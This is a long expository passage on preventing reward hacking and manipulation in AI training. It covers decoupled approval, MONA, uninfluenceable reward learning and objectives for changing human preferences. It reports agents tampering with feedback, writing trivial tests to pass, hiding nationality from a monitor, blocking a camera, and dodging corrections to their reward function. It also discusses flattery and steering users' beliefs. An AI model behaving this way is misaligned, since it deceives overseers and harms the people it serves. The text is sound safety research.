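Ordinary training on approval follows the same steps, except that the query is always the action the AI has just taken.

Suppose an assistant can give frank advice, which the overseer values at 1, or flattery, which the overseer values at 0. Flattery also puts the overseer in a good mood, so they add 5 points to their next rating.

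| Action carried out | Rating if asked about frank advice | Rating if asked about flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Frank advice | 1 | 0 |
| Flattery | 6 | 5 |

In ordinary training, the overseer rates each action after the AI has carried it out. Frank advice then gets 1 and flattery gets 5, so the training favours flattery. With decoupling, frank advice scores one point more than flattery whichever of the two the AI carried out, so the training favours frankness.

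The general argument is short. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the overseer's real opinion of $k$, and let $c$ be the amount that the effects of $a$ add to the rating. The average change to the policy is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\right] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\right],$$

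where $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$ is the direction of change that makes $k$ more likely. The last term splits into a product because the AI draws $a$ and $k$ independently. Its second factor is zero because probabilities always add up to 1, so $c$ has no effect on average.

This proof assumes that an action shifts every rating by the same amount, whatever the AI asks about. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call *self-aggrandizing* actions, which raise the rating only when the question is about that same action. Flattery would be self-aggrandizing if it gave the overseer a taste for flattery and not just a good mood.

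Suppose flattering the overseer adds 5 points to their ratings of flattery and nothing to their ratings of frank advice. If the AI flatters with probability $p$, a query about flattery gets $5p$ on average and a query about frank advice gets 1. Training favours flattery once $p$ is above 0.2. Below that, it still favours frankness, which fits the researchers' suggestion that a guarantee might survive if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough. But this assumes the overseer's new taste for flattery fades after each rating. A lasting taste would build up, so decoupling protects much better against an overseer's passing moods than against changes in what they want.

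### Apples and movable feedback

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks in this world represents the agent's rating, so the agent can change the rating it receives by pushing or throwing the blocks. The researchers used a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards instead of a human overseer. It gave accurate ratings but didn't penalise the agent for moving the blocks.

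| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on true rewards that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from myopic approval. Agents trained this way didn't seek out the blocks, but threw any they came across on the way to the apples. Decoupling reduced tampering to 6 per cent, the same rate as for an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. These figures are averages over only two training runs, although most results differed little between runs.

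The detector caught every case of tampering by a separate agent that hadn't trained against it. The agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

Decoupling makes the overseer's job harder, because they have to judge an action without seeing what it would have led to. The experiment didn't test whether people could do this, since the simulated overseer already had the answers.

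### The MONA objective

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use myopic approval to try to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an AI gets a high score through an undesired plan that needs at least two steps to work. They call their method MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

In state $s_i$, an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action $a$ that maximises

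$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward for a step, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. A MONA agent instead maximises

$$r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer must make this forecast without seeing the action's results.

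Farquhar and colleagues use the path criterion to prove that a MONA agent has no control incentive on later states or rewards, while an ordinary agent has one on all of them. The MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's rating of its current action. An LCDT agent would ignore that influence too, so it would have no reason to seek approval.

A two-step version of the three-plan example shows the difference. The AI first decides whether to falsify its records, which loses it half a point. It then chooses between the considerate plan and the disliked one. The overseer rates the considerate plan 9 and the disliked plan 8, which is its worth of 10 minus 2 for doing what people dislike. If false records have hidden the problem, the overseer rates the disliked plan 10.

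An ordinary agent falsifies the records, because doing so and then carrying out the disliked plan earns 9.5, while leaving them alone and being considerate earns 9. In the first step, a MONA agent leaves the records alone because falsifying them would lose it half a point. In the second, it chooses the considerate plan, which earns 9, over the disliked one, which earns 8. It still acts to gain approval, but only for its current step.

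The AI won't falsify the records if the overseer sees no benefit in it worth half a point, even if they don't realise it is the start of a deception. But the overseer must foresee that people will dislike the second plan, because otherwise the overseer would rate it 10 and the AI would choose it. The overseer must also recognise useful preparation. If asking people what they want loses the AI half a point, it will ask only if the overseer expects the answers to be worth more than that.

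The agent will still exploit an opportunity it didn't create. If someone else has already falsified the records, it chooses the disliked plan, just as the myopic apple collector threw any blocks it found.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks. In the two that used language models, both methods received the same step-by-step rewards. In the coding task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer.

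After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA agents scored lower on the training reward but higher on good tests they hadn't seen. They had tried the same trick during training, but easy tests raise the reward only in the second step, and MONA gives the first step no credit for that.

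In the loan task, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that the right answer always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. A right decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

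The MONA agents scored about that much. The ordinary agents scored higher by describing the finances of English applicants more negatively than those of Welsh ones, which got past a monitor that checked for references to nationality. The MONA agents therefore missed a large part of the available reward, but in this task an agent could earn that part only by doing what the designers had forbidden.

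The third task, Camera Dropbox, uses a 16-square grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns a point for each box it pushes into the hole, but a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both in and earn two points. The overseer's forecast came from a computed policy that solved the task as intended.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from data that the MONA researchers released. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 per cent of episodes, and did the task as intended in 7.7 per cent. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9 per cent, so it earned about half the reward that the ordinary agent usually collected. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from an agent that always cheated, and it stopped cheating. This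 is good evidence that MONA works by changing which behaviour is rewarded, and not only by keeping the agent from discovering the trick.

Another experiment, a series of auctions, was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary agents to collude on low prices and MONA agents not to. The ordinary agents tried several ways of colluding but eventually bid up to their limits, as the MONA agents did.

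How much useful performance MONA loses depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent is optimal if the overseer's forecasts are perfect, and does at least as well as an expert if the forecasts correctly predict how the expert would do taking over after each step. But the agent is unlikely to learn a good strategy that the overseer can't appreciate in advance. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because they thought better monitoring would be enough for those systems.

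### Keeping outcomes out of the forecast

An overseer who is unsure how useful a step is might want to test it and observe the result. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a separate, unchanging model make a decision from each rewritten application, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. Although the agent's own training was still myopic, it soon learned to cheat again by conveying nationality through the tone of its summary, which affected the other model's decisions.

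Asking better forecasters can cause the same problem. If the overseer sets up a prediction market on how well each loan summary will score, traders may notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then reward the agent for a trick the overseer hasn't noticed. Farquhar and colleagues consider it safest to ask whether the step would help the overseer finish the task personally. This is also the most restrictive option, since it rewards only steps that the overseer could follow up. They expect it will often be better to ask how useful the step looks if the AI carries on, without watching what the AI then does.

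Both options take up a lot of an expert's time, so developers would probably train a model to imitate the overseer. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox with two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting cheating. The approval was the difference between their predictions. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

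This run is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. It lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Longer training might make the agent competent or teach it to exploit mistakes in the classifiers.

### What a longer or shorter horizon does

MONA is based on the assumption that an AI is safer if it doesn't plan for later rewards. Krueger and colleagues had also recommended making recommender systems myopic, but other researchers had found that incentives to influence people can arise within a single step. Carroll and colleagues try to reconcile these findings in their work on changing and influenceable reward functions. They say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes people's preferences develop differently than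 they would have if the AI had done nothing. This definition is broader than that of a control incentive because it includes side effects.

A longer horizon gives an AI time for influence that takes many steps, and time for the gains to exceed the losses. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man, Bob. He hates the first one, so the AI loses 100 points, but it turns him into a believer, and the AI gains 100 points for each one after that. The AI breaks even over two steps, and its best policy over three or more is to convert him.

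Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple case. A person can have one of two sets of preferences, and the AI can permanently switch the person from the first to the second. Each step is rewarded according to the preferences the person has at that step. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the switch than without it, then with a long enough horizon every optimal policy makes the switch. Switching loses a one-off amount of reward $C$ but gains $g$ at every later step, so it increases total reward once more than $C/g$ steps follow. The condition is weak, because the new preferences need only be somewhat easier to satisfy. The proof doesn't cover people who can change their minds back.

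A shorter horizon can also create an incentive to influence users, because it excludes the later losses that influence causes. Clickbait gets a click but erodes the user's trust over time, so a recommender that optimizes only for the next step shows it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

The recommender with three feeds, from the discussion of path-specific objectives, shows both effects. If it counts only today's clicks, it chooses clickbait, which gets 6. If it also counts tomorrow's, it chooses the habit-forming feed, which gets 12.4. Under MONA, the choice depends on what the overseer forecasts. The table compares an overseer who estimates the lasting benefit to the user (these values are made up) with one who correctly predicts tomorrow's clicks.

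| Feed | Clicks today | Forecast of benefit to the user | Total | Forecast of tomorrow's clicks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 5 | 4 | 9 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Habit-forming | 4 | 1 | 5 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| Clickbait | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |

Even an AI that doesn't plan beyond today will choose the habit-forming feed over the useful one if its overseer rewards each step by forecasting clicks rather than benefit. A short horizon therefore protects users only if the overseer judges by something other than the score that rewarded manipulation.

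A compromise between MONA and ordinary training is to let the agent plan a few steps ahead. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons led to more cheating, but they also helped agents complete the task when the forecasts were poor. The researchers could find a safe horizon in that environment because they knew how many steps the cheating took. Longer horizons don't always improve performance. Farquhar and colleagues built a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91.

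### Flattery within a single reply

MONA doesn't remove a chatbot's incentive to flatter or mislead the person who rates its reply, because that person reads the reply before rating it, and the reply can influence them within that single step. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't solve sycophancy.

In the three-plan example, suppose the AI can hide the disliked part of a plan in the same message that proposes it. Hiding it reduces the overseer's 10 to 9.5, which is still higher than the considerate plan's 9. The chatbots trained on simulated users mostly learned from conversations of one or two turns, so MONA would probably have prevented little of the harm they did.

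Carroll and colleagues liken standard training on human ratings to scoring an AI by a person's final preferences, because raters judge a reply using beliefs and tastes that the reply may already have changed. Under that standard, the AI gains reward by converting Bob even if it looks only one step ahead.

Decoupled approval doesn't solve this either. A chatbot could send the user one reply and ask for a rating of another, but someone still has to read the reply they rate. That reply can then persuade them, which breaks the assumption that ratings shift by the same amount whatever the AI asks about.

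Some remedies make the overseer harder to mislead. Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with *scalable oversight*, methods that help people judge work they couldn't check unaided, and making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. For example, an overseer might rate a long report one page at a time, because the report could introduce a false premise on its first page and rely on it on its tenth. The AI could also explain its action before the overseer rates it, which would help the overseer see why an unfamiliar step is useful. But the researchers warn that this also gives the AI another chance to persuade the overseer.

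The overseer also doesn't have to be the user. If a clinician rates a therapy chatbot's replies, the chatbot gains nothing from a user's gratitude unless that gratitude impresses the clinician. A clinician who isn't tempted to drink is less likely to reward replies that encourage drinking. But the chatbot then has an incentive to please and persuade the clinician, and the user's wishes count only as far as the clinician understands and respects them.

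Farquhar and colleagues discuss another approach, proposed by Liang and others in 2025, which aims to reduce sycophancy by showing raters a simulated outcome of a reply before they judge it. A user who sees that flattering advice would end badly is less likely to reward it. But the rating then depends on outcomes, and in the loan task, feedback based on outcomes brought back multi-step cheating. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prefer forecasts for future systems with superhuman abilities. For a chatbot that answers one question at a time, flattery is the more immediate danger, and simulated outcomes may well be the better choice if the simulation is accurate and the chatbot can't influence it.

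## Learning what people want when their wants can change

An AI that gains nothing from people's reactions still has to find out what they want. In the three-plan example, the designer subtracted 2 points for doing what people dislike, but nobody could assign a number to everything a person likes and dislikes. Designers therefore often have an AI learn people's wants from what they say and choose. This method keeps manipulation out of the objective only if the AI can't raise its score by changing what it learns.

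### A frozen model of the user

*Agent Incentives* describes a recommender that scores a point each time a user clicks on a post it suggests. The recommender may gain by provoking strong feelings, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. In the paper's redesign, the designers train a separate model of the user's preferences and score the recommender on the clicks this model predicts instead of the user's actual clicks. If they then stop updating the model, it records only what the user liked at one time.

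Posts can still change the user's opinions, but no causal path leads from the changed opinions to the score, so the recommender has no control incentive on them. It does have one on the predicted clicks, so it still selects posts to suit the model's description of the user, which may no longer fit the actual user well.

The model has to predict what the original user would click on, without the effects of earlier posts. On the site that suggests five posts in turn, users have a 0.4 chance of clicking on a first panda post, and those who click on it then click on all the others. If the site shows only pandas, users see 2.6 posts on average and click on 2 of them, so the recorded click rate is 77 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for cats. A model trained on those records would rank pandas above cats, and the recommender would go on turning users into panda fans. *Agent Incentives* suggests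 training the model on posts that users see one at a time, which would give pandas their original click rate of 40 per cent.

People's answers also depend on how the question is asked. *Constructive Alignment* reviews experiments in which people preferred a medical treatment when researchers described its results by how many patients survived rather than how many died, although the two descriptions were equivalent. People also express different preferences when they choose between options than when they rate or price them. A frozen model therefore preserves the answers to one set of questions, asked in one way.

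### Correcting the model later

The designers will eventually want to correct a frozen model, and an AI that plans ahead may then have a reason to avoid the correction. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates this with a small grid in which an agent should collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards it for collecting rocks. A user corrects the mistake if the agent passes by, but the agent can also reach the reward function's settings and change them itself.

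An ordinary agent changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds earn points, then collects both. Designers can prevent this by having the agent judge every possible future by its *current* reward function, because changing the settings then brings no benefit. But if this agent foresees that a correction would make it stop collecting rocks, it avoids the user and keeps collecting them.

A further change removes that motive. The agent plans as if it would always pursue its current reward function, even though it will switch after a correction. It then doesn't avoid the user or change the settings, so the correction takes effect and it collects diamonds. This is another form of indifference, and the agent again doesn't prepare for corrections. It may spend hours carrying rocks to the collection point and then have to clear them away to make room for diamonds.

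The guarantee also requires that nobody else reacts to the agent's reward function. If users treat an assistant differently once they see what it has learned about them, the assistant may gain by changing what it has learned.

### When an agent can steer what it learns

An AI could instead treat a correction as evidence about what it should have been doing all along. It would then have a reason to ask people early, but might also have a reason to ask in a way that gets a convenient answer. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it can benefit from steering the learning.

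They call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions can't change. Let $h$ be everything the agent has done and observed, $\mu$ a possible environment and $R$ a possible reward function. The process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule $P(R\mid\mu)$ links reward functions to environments so that, for every $h$,

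$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

The agent's actions can help it discover which environment it is in, but they don't affect which reward function goes with that environment.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a child choosing between banking and medicine, who asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier way to collect reward. A child who has learned to value banking gets a reward of 10 from it, while a child who has learned to value medicine gets a reward of 1 from medicine.

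If the child knows that the parents agree but not which career they favour, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child learns nothing by asking, and simply chooses the parent whose answer gives a reward of 10 instead of 1.

The child would still ask the mother if doing so lost 1 point, whichever career followed, because 9 is more than 1. Yet asking her is worse by both the banker's standard, which would give 10 without the deduction, and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues call a process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change the reward function it expects to learn, averaged over the possible answers. They prove that any riggable process can lead to this kind of certain loss if the reward functions are swapped or rescaled in a suitable way, and that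 an unriggable one never does.

An unriggable learning process can still give an agent a bad incentive. Suppose a coin toss decides both which side an agent plays at chess and which side it gets a point for. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to get the point when its *opponent* wins. The chance that a white win is rewarded remains one half, so by the definition the agent hasn't rigged the process. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the switch.

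### Pointless questions and questions never asked

Armstrong and colleagues modelled the career example as a small grid. The agent can walk to the mother, the nearer father, some money or a stethoscope, and it loses 0.1 points with each step. Until it asks a parent, it values each career at half its full reward. They compared this ordinary learner with one for which the correct career is whatever the mother *would* say if asked, and judged both by the mother's answer.

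| What the agent knows about the parents | What the ordinary learner does | Its own estimate of its score | Its true score | True score of the other learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
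| They agree, but it doesn't know on what | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the ordinary learner crosses the grid to hear an answer it can already predict, because only the spoken answer raises the value of the money from 5 to 10. The case where both parents say "doctor" is more worrying. The agent never asks because it can predict the answer perfectly. A commercial assistant with the same flaw would avoid asking customers about plans it predicted they would reject.

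The better learner uses a counterfactual, which Armstrong and colleagues illustrate with an envelope. If designers tell an agent to maximise the reward that somebody *will* write in an envelope in an hour, the agent can write its own. If they specify the reward that somebody *would have* written if the agent had never been switched on, the agent can still put a note in the envelope, but the note doesn't change its goal. The same method makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy, and the agent pursues the reward function it would have learned by following that policy.

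An agent of this kind still has an incentive to learn people's preferences, even though it can't gain by changing them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* warns that it might forcefully interrogate people to find out what they want. It may also ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the default policy. For example, if the AI shows somebody an article that the default policy would never have shown, and the article changes their mind, the AI keeps acting on their old opinion.

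Another uninfluenceable design does without the default policy. It treats people's true wants as a hidden quantity and everything they say as evidence about it. The designer has to supply an account of how people's words relate to their wants, because the AI can't learn this from data when nobody observes the true wants directly. If the account is wrong, the AI may dismiss a sincere correction as uninformative. As a safeguard, designers could make the AI indifferent to changes in the learning process, so that people could switch the learning off if it caused trouble.

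That safeguard is important because uninfluenceable learning is hard to combine with human control. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers would therefore have to decide many things in advance, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking one.

### Fanatics and yes-men

It is unclear how to define what people would have wanted, so *Optimisation in manipulating humans* looks for a way to detect manipulation without such a definition. An AI that has to satisfy human preferences and can also change them might turn people into fanatics for whichever goal is easiest for it to achieve. In the career example, it would make both parents passionate about banking.

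What the AI makes the parents fanatical about depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If medicine were worth 20 points instead of 1, the AI would make them passionate about medicine. If the AI had no influence over the parents, changing the scale would not affect what they ended up wanting. This suggests testing for influence by changing the scale a little and seeing whether people's final values change. If they do, the AI is probably shaping those values.

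The test fails if the AI can turn people into yes-men instead. A yes-man parent approves of whichever career pays best, banking or medicine. The AI therefore makes the same change to the parents whatever the scale, and the test does not detect the problem. Other people may also find yes-men harder to notice than fanatics, because yes-men have no strange new cause.

This case violates the conditions on learning, because a yes-man's answer depends on what the AI proposes, which makes the learning process riggable. But to apply those conditions, a designer has to know how the AI's behaviour affects people's answers, and the scale test was meant to work without that knowledge.

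### Bob and the conspiracy theories

These methods treat influence as distorting the facts about what a person wants. But people's wants also change for good reasons, and an AI may contribute to the change. In their work on changing and influenceable reward functions, Carroll and colleagues model both these changes and the AI's influence on them.

The standard model in reinforcement learning has states of the world, actions, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's *cognitive state* $\theta$, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the AI's action $a$ affects both the world and the person, according to the probabilities

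$$T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

When a person's wants can change, the same event can be good by one of their reward functions and bad by another, so we have to choose which one to use to evaluate each step before we can say what the AI should do.

Their main example is Bob, whom an AI can lead to believe in conspiracy theories. A step with conspiracy theories is worth −100 to him in his natural state and 100 once he believes, and he returns to his natural state whenever the AI does nothing for a step. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to him in either state and the AI plans for ten steps.

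If the AI evaluates each step by how Bob feels at the time, conversion is worth 800 in total, so the AI converts him. If it evaluates all ten steps by his initial preferences, conversion is worth −1,000, so it leaves him alone.

The same rule works against Bob if he is already a believer when the designers learn his preferences. By those preferences, ten steps of conspiracy theories are worth 1,000, so the AI keeps showing them, even though he would recover if it stopped. If he lost interest by chance, the AI would draw him back in, against his wishes at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Relearning his preferences periodically might not help, because if Bob is still a believer, he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

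A frozen preference model carries the same risk. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose designers learn what a user, Charlie, wants and then train the chatbot to satisfy those wants over long simulated conversations. If Charlie approves of his unhealthy thought patterns at the start, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would soon have started questioning them. Nobody has manipulated Charlie's answers, and the model of his preferences may be perfectly accurate.

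Scoring by initial preferences doesn't always prevent influence, either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek dreams of being a poet, although the life wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become one. Once he is a poet, he comes to hate it and values each further step at −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his original ambition is being fulfilled. The AI changes his preferences as a side effect of pursuing the outcome he first wanted, not because it gains from the change.

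### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing which preferences count. The table shows the result of applying each one to Bob's case over ten steps, using the same numbers.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | If Bob starts in his natural state | If Bob starts as a believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at that step | Converts him | Keeps him a believer |
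| Final reward | Those he has at the end | Converts him | Keeps him a believer |
| Initial reward | Those he has at the start | Leaves him alone | Keeps him a believer |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had at that step without the AI | Leaves him alone | Shows him theories once more, then lets him recover |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at that step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Lets him recover |
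| Myopic reward | Those he has at that step, with no thought for later steps | Leaves him alone | Keeps him a believer |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice | Depends on the designer's choice |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have | Leaves him alone | Lets him recover |

Six of the eight objectives permit unwanted influence in at least one of the researchers' examples. Real-time reward resembles the objective of recommenders that maximise clicks over a long period. Final reward, which resembles standard training on human ratings, gives the AI even more freedom to influence people, because it ignores everything the person thought before the AI influenced them. Initial reward leads to lock-in and to Derek's unhappy career.

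Natural shifts reward evaluates each step using the preferences people would have had by default, as some path-specific objectives do. It allows people's preferences to change, but only in ways they would have changed without the AI. It also fails Derek, who would have kept dreaming of poetry if nobody had interfered. Myopic reward protects Bob in his natural state because the first step loses 100 points, but it permits clickbait, which earns reward immediately.

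Privileged reward works if the designer picks a good set of preferences. Carroll and colleagues count Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought things through as an example. But someone has to decide which preferences those are, and serving even the right ones can change people. If the designer treats Derek's ambition to be a poet as his true preference, the AI makes him a poet, and he then loses that ambition.

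The other two objectives avoid unwanted influence by allowing the AI to do very little. Constrained real-time reward permits only policies under which people's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the AI. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues considered, the best such policy is to do nothing. Even a good restaurant recommendation may leave the user with a new favourite dish, which the constraint forbids.

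### Influence that every self would accept

*ParetoUD* is the researchers' own proposal for an objective that allows some influence without having to define which kinds are legitimate. It has two parts. A policy $\pi$ is *unambiguously desirable* if

$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi)\;\ge\;\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\text{do nothing})\quad\text{for every reachable }\theta,$$

where $\mathrm{EU}_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged by cognitive state $\theta$, and a state is reachable if some policy of the AI could bring it about. Doing nothing always passes this test. The AI must therefore also choose a policy that is *Pareto efficient* among those that pass, which means that no other passing policy is better by one reward function and at least as good by all the rest.

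For example, suppose an AI tutor could teach somebody to enjoy a foreign language. The learner's preferences before and after the lessons judge the options as follows:

| Option | Value by preferences before | Value by preferences after |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Dull lessons | 1 | 7 |
| Steady lessons | 2 | 10 |
| Gentle lessons | 3 | 8 |
| Intensive lessons | −1 | 50 |

Intensive lessons are not unambiguously desirable, because the learner as they are now would slightly prefer no lessons. Dull lessons and doing nothing are also ruled out, because steady lessons are better than both by either standard. That leaves steady and gentle lessons, and ParetoUD allows the tutor to choose either. ParetoUD can therefore permit an AI to change people's preferences, which the constrained objective never permits.

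ParetoUD also avoids comparing one self's points with another's. Multiplying all the numbers in either column by ten would leave the same two options. An AI that maximises real-time reward constantly makes such comparisons, so it can gain by creating a self whose preferences are easy to satisfy.

But every reachable self gets a veto, including selves that exist only if the AI manipulates the person. Suppose Bob in his natural state values good science reporting at 5 and Bob the believer would value it at −5. ParetoUD forbids the AI from showing Bob good science reporting, even if he is not a believer and the AI has no plan to make him one. A more persuasive AI can create more such selves, so it has to satisfy more of them. If an AI could talk people into anything, some possible self would object to almost everything it might do.

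*Constructive Alignment* criticises ParetoUD for this conservatism and says that inaction always satisfies it, which is slightly overstated. Inaction always passes the test of unambiguous desirability, but it isn't Pareto efficient if another passing option is better by anyone's standard, as the steady lessons are. The complaint about conservatism is still fair in practice, because people's possible selves disagree about most things that matter to them. Carroll and colleagues themselves name conservatism as the main drawback, and add that if an AI can do nothing unambiguously good in some area, designers should ask whether to build it at all.

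### Help without an ideal objective

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no straightforward solution, and perhaps no definitive account of what is optimal for a person whose preferences change. They examined eight objectives in small invented problems. Their examples are strong evidence against using any of the eight everywhere, because a single bad case shows that an objective can fail. The examples are weaker evidence that no good objective exists, since the researchers did not prove that every possible objective must fail.

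The analysis assumes that the AI knows all of a person's possible preferences and how its actions affect them. Real systems would have to learn both, but better data would not remove the difficulty in Bob's case, which remains even when the AI has all this information.

It is also hard because the rewards leave out something important. Carroll and colleagues give an example with the same mathematical structure in which the influence can seem desirable. Suppose the AI could introduce Bob to exercise, which he hates at first and then loves. With values of −100 and 100, many people would want the AI to do what they would forbid in the case of conspiracy theories. A rule that looks only at the rewards must give the same answer in both cases.

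Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. People have no agreed theory of how to help someone whose preferences are changing, yet they usually manage to help one another in ways they find acceptable. The researchers suggest that AI assistants might do the same. They compare this with voting, which societies use despite proofs that no method of combining people's preferences has every desirable property.

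This reply is persuasive about what designers should aim for, since a chatbot that sometimes misjudges how hard to encourage a user could still be much better than one that never encourages anyone. It is less persuasive as a description of something to maximise. A friend giving advice doesn't test thousands of phrasings to find the one that scores best, but an AI trained to maximise a measure of acceptable help would search for forms of influence that score well on the measure but aren't acceptable, much as the chatbots trained with a filter learned the kinds of pressure that the filter missed.

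It also matters who decides what was acceptable. If the AI's score depends on the person's opinion afterwards, the objective is final reward again, and Bob the believer will say he is grateful. So acceptability probably works better as a limit that other people check than as a score the AI tries to raise.

### Which changes are legitimate

Asking people in advance how they want to change settles only some cases. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget those instructions and order fast food. The assistant could treat this as a moment of weakness she had foreseen or as a real change of mind. Their model can't represent her wish directly, because its reward functions evaluate what happens to her, not changes from one reward function to another. They suggest that future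 work add such *meta-preferences*.

Some people don't want AI to influence them in any direction. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 per cent of survey respondents objected to an AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, making this the most disliked quality in the survey. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias, though they disagreed about which way AI systems were biased. A designer can respect these objections to open persuasion fairly easily, but they are less helpful for designing a recommender that changes people's tastes through what it shows them, without arguing for anything.

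*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) looks at people whose moral judgements change between rounds of feedback. It argues that an AI should follow legitimate changes, since users will trust it less if it doesn't, but may ignore other changes. A later judgement deserves more weight if it reflects careful thought, and less if the person overlooked some of the information they were given. Designers can follow a legitimate change by giving some judgements more weight than others, or handle mere inconsistency with training methods that tolerate random errors. To choose between these methods, they have to know why the judgement changed, which they may not be able to tell from the feedback alone.

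*Constructive Alignment* sets out five conditions on how an AI may change people while it pursues their well-being:

- *Inner coherence* limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, sense of identity and deeper values.
- *Reflective endorsement* requires that the person, looking back at the end, should not strongly wish that things had gone differently.
- *Bounded influence* limits how far and how fast the AI may move people's preferences away from a chosen baseline.
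- *Epistemic integrity* requires that the AI should not, on average, make people's factual beliefs less accurate where their preferences depend on those beliefs.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty* tells the AI to keep people's options open when it isn't sure what they want.

Epistemic integrity can distinguish the two stories about Bob that have identical rewards, because converting him to conspiracy theories makes his beliefs less accurate and introducing him to exercise needn't. It also explains why correcting a mistake is often a legitimate way to change what someone wants. Earlier work by the *Constructive Alignment* researchers found that students' preferences about their education rested partly on false popular theories, and changed once they learned the theories were wrong. But the condition covers only factual errors, so it doesn't apply to Derek, who may have been right about poetry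 and wrong only about whether he would enjoy writing it for a living.

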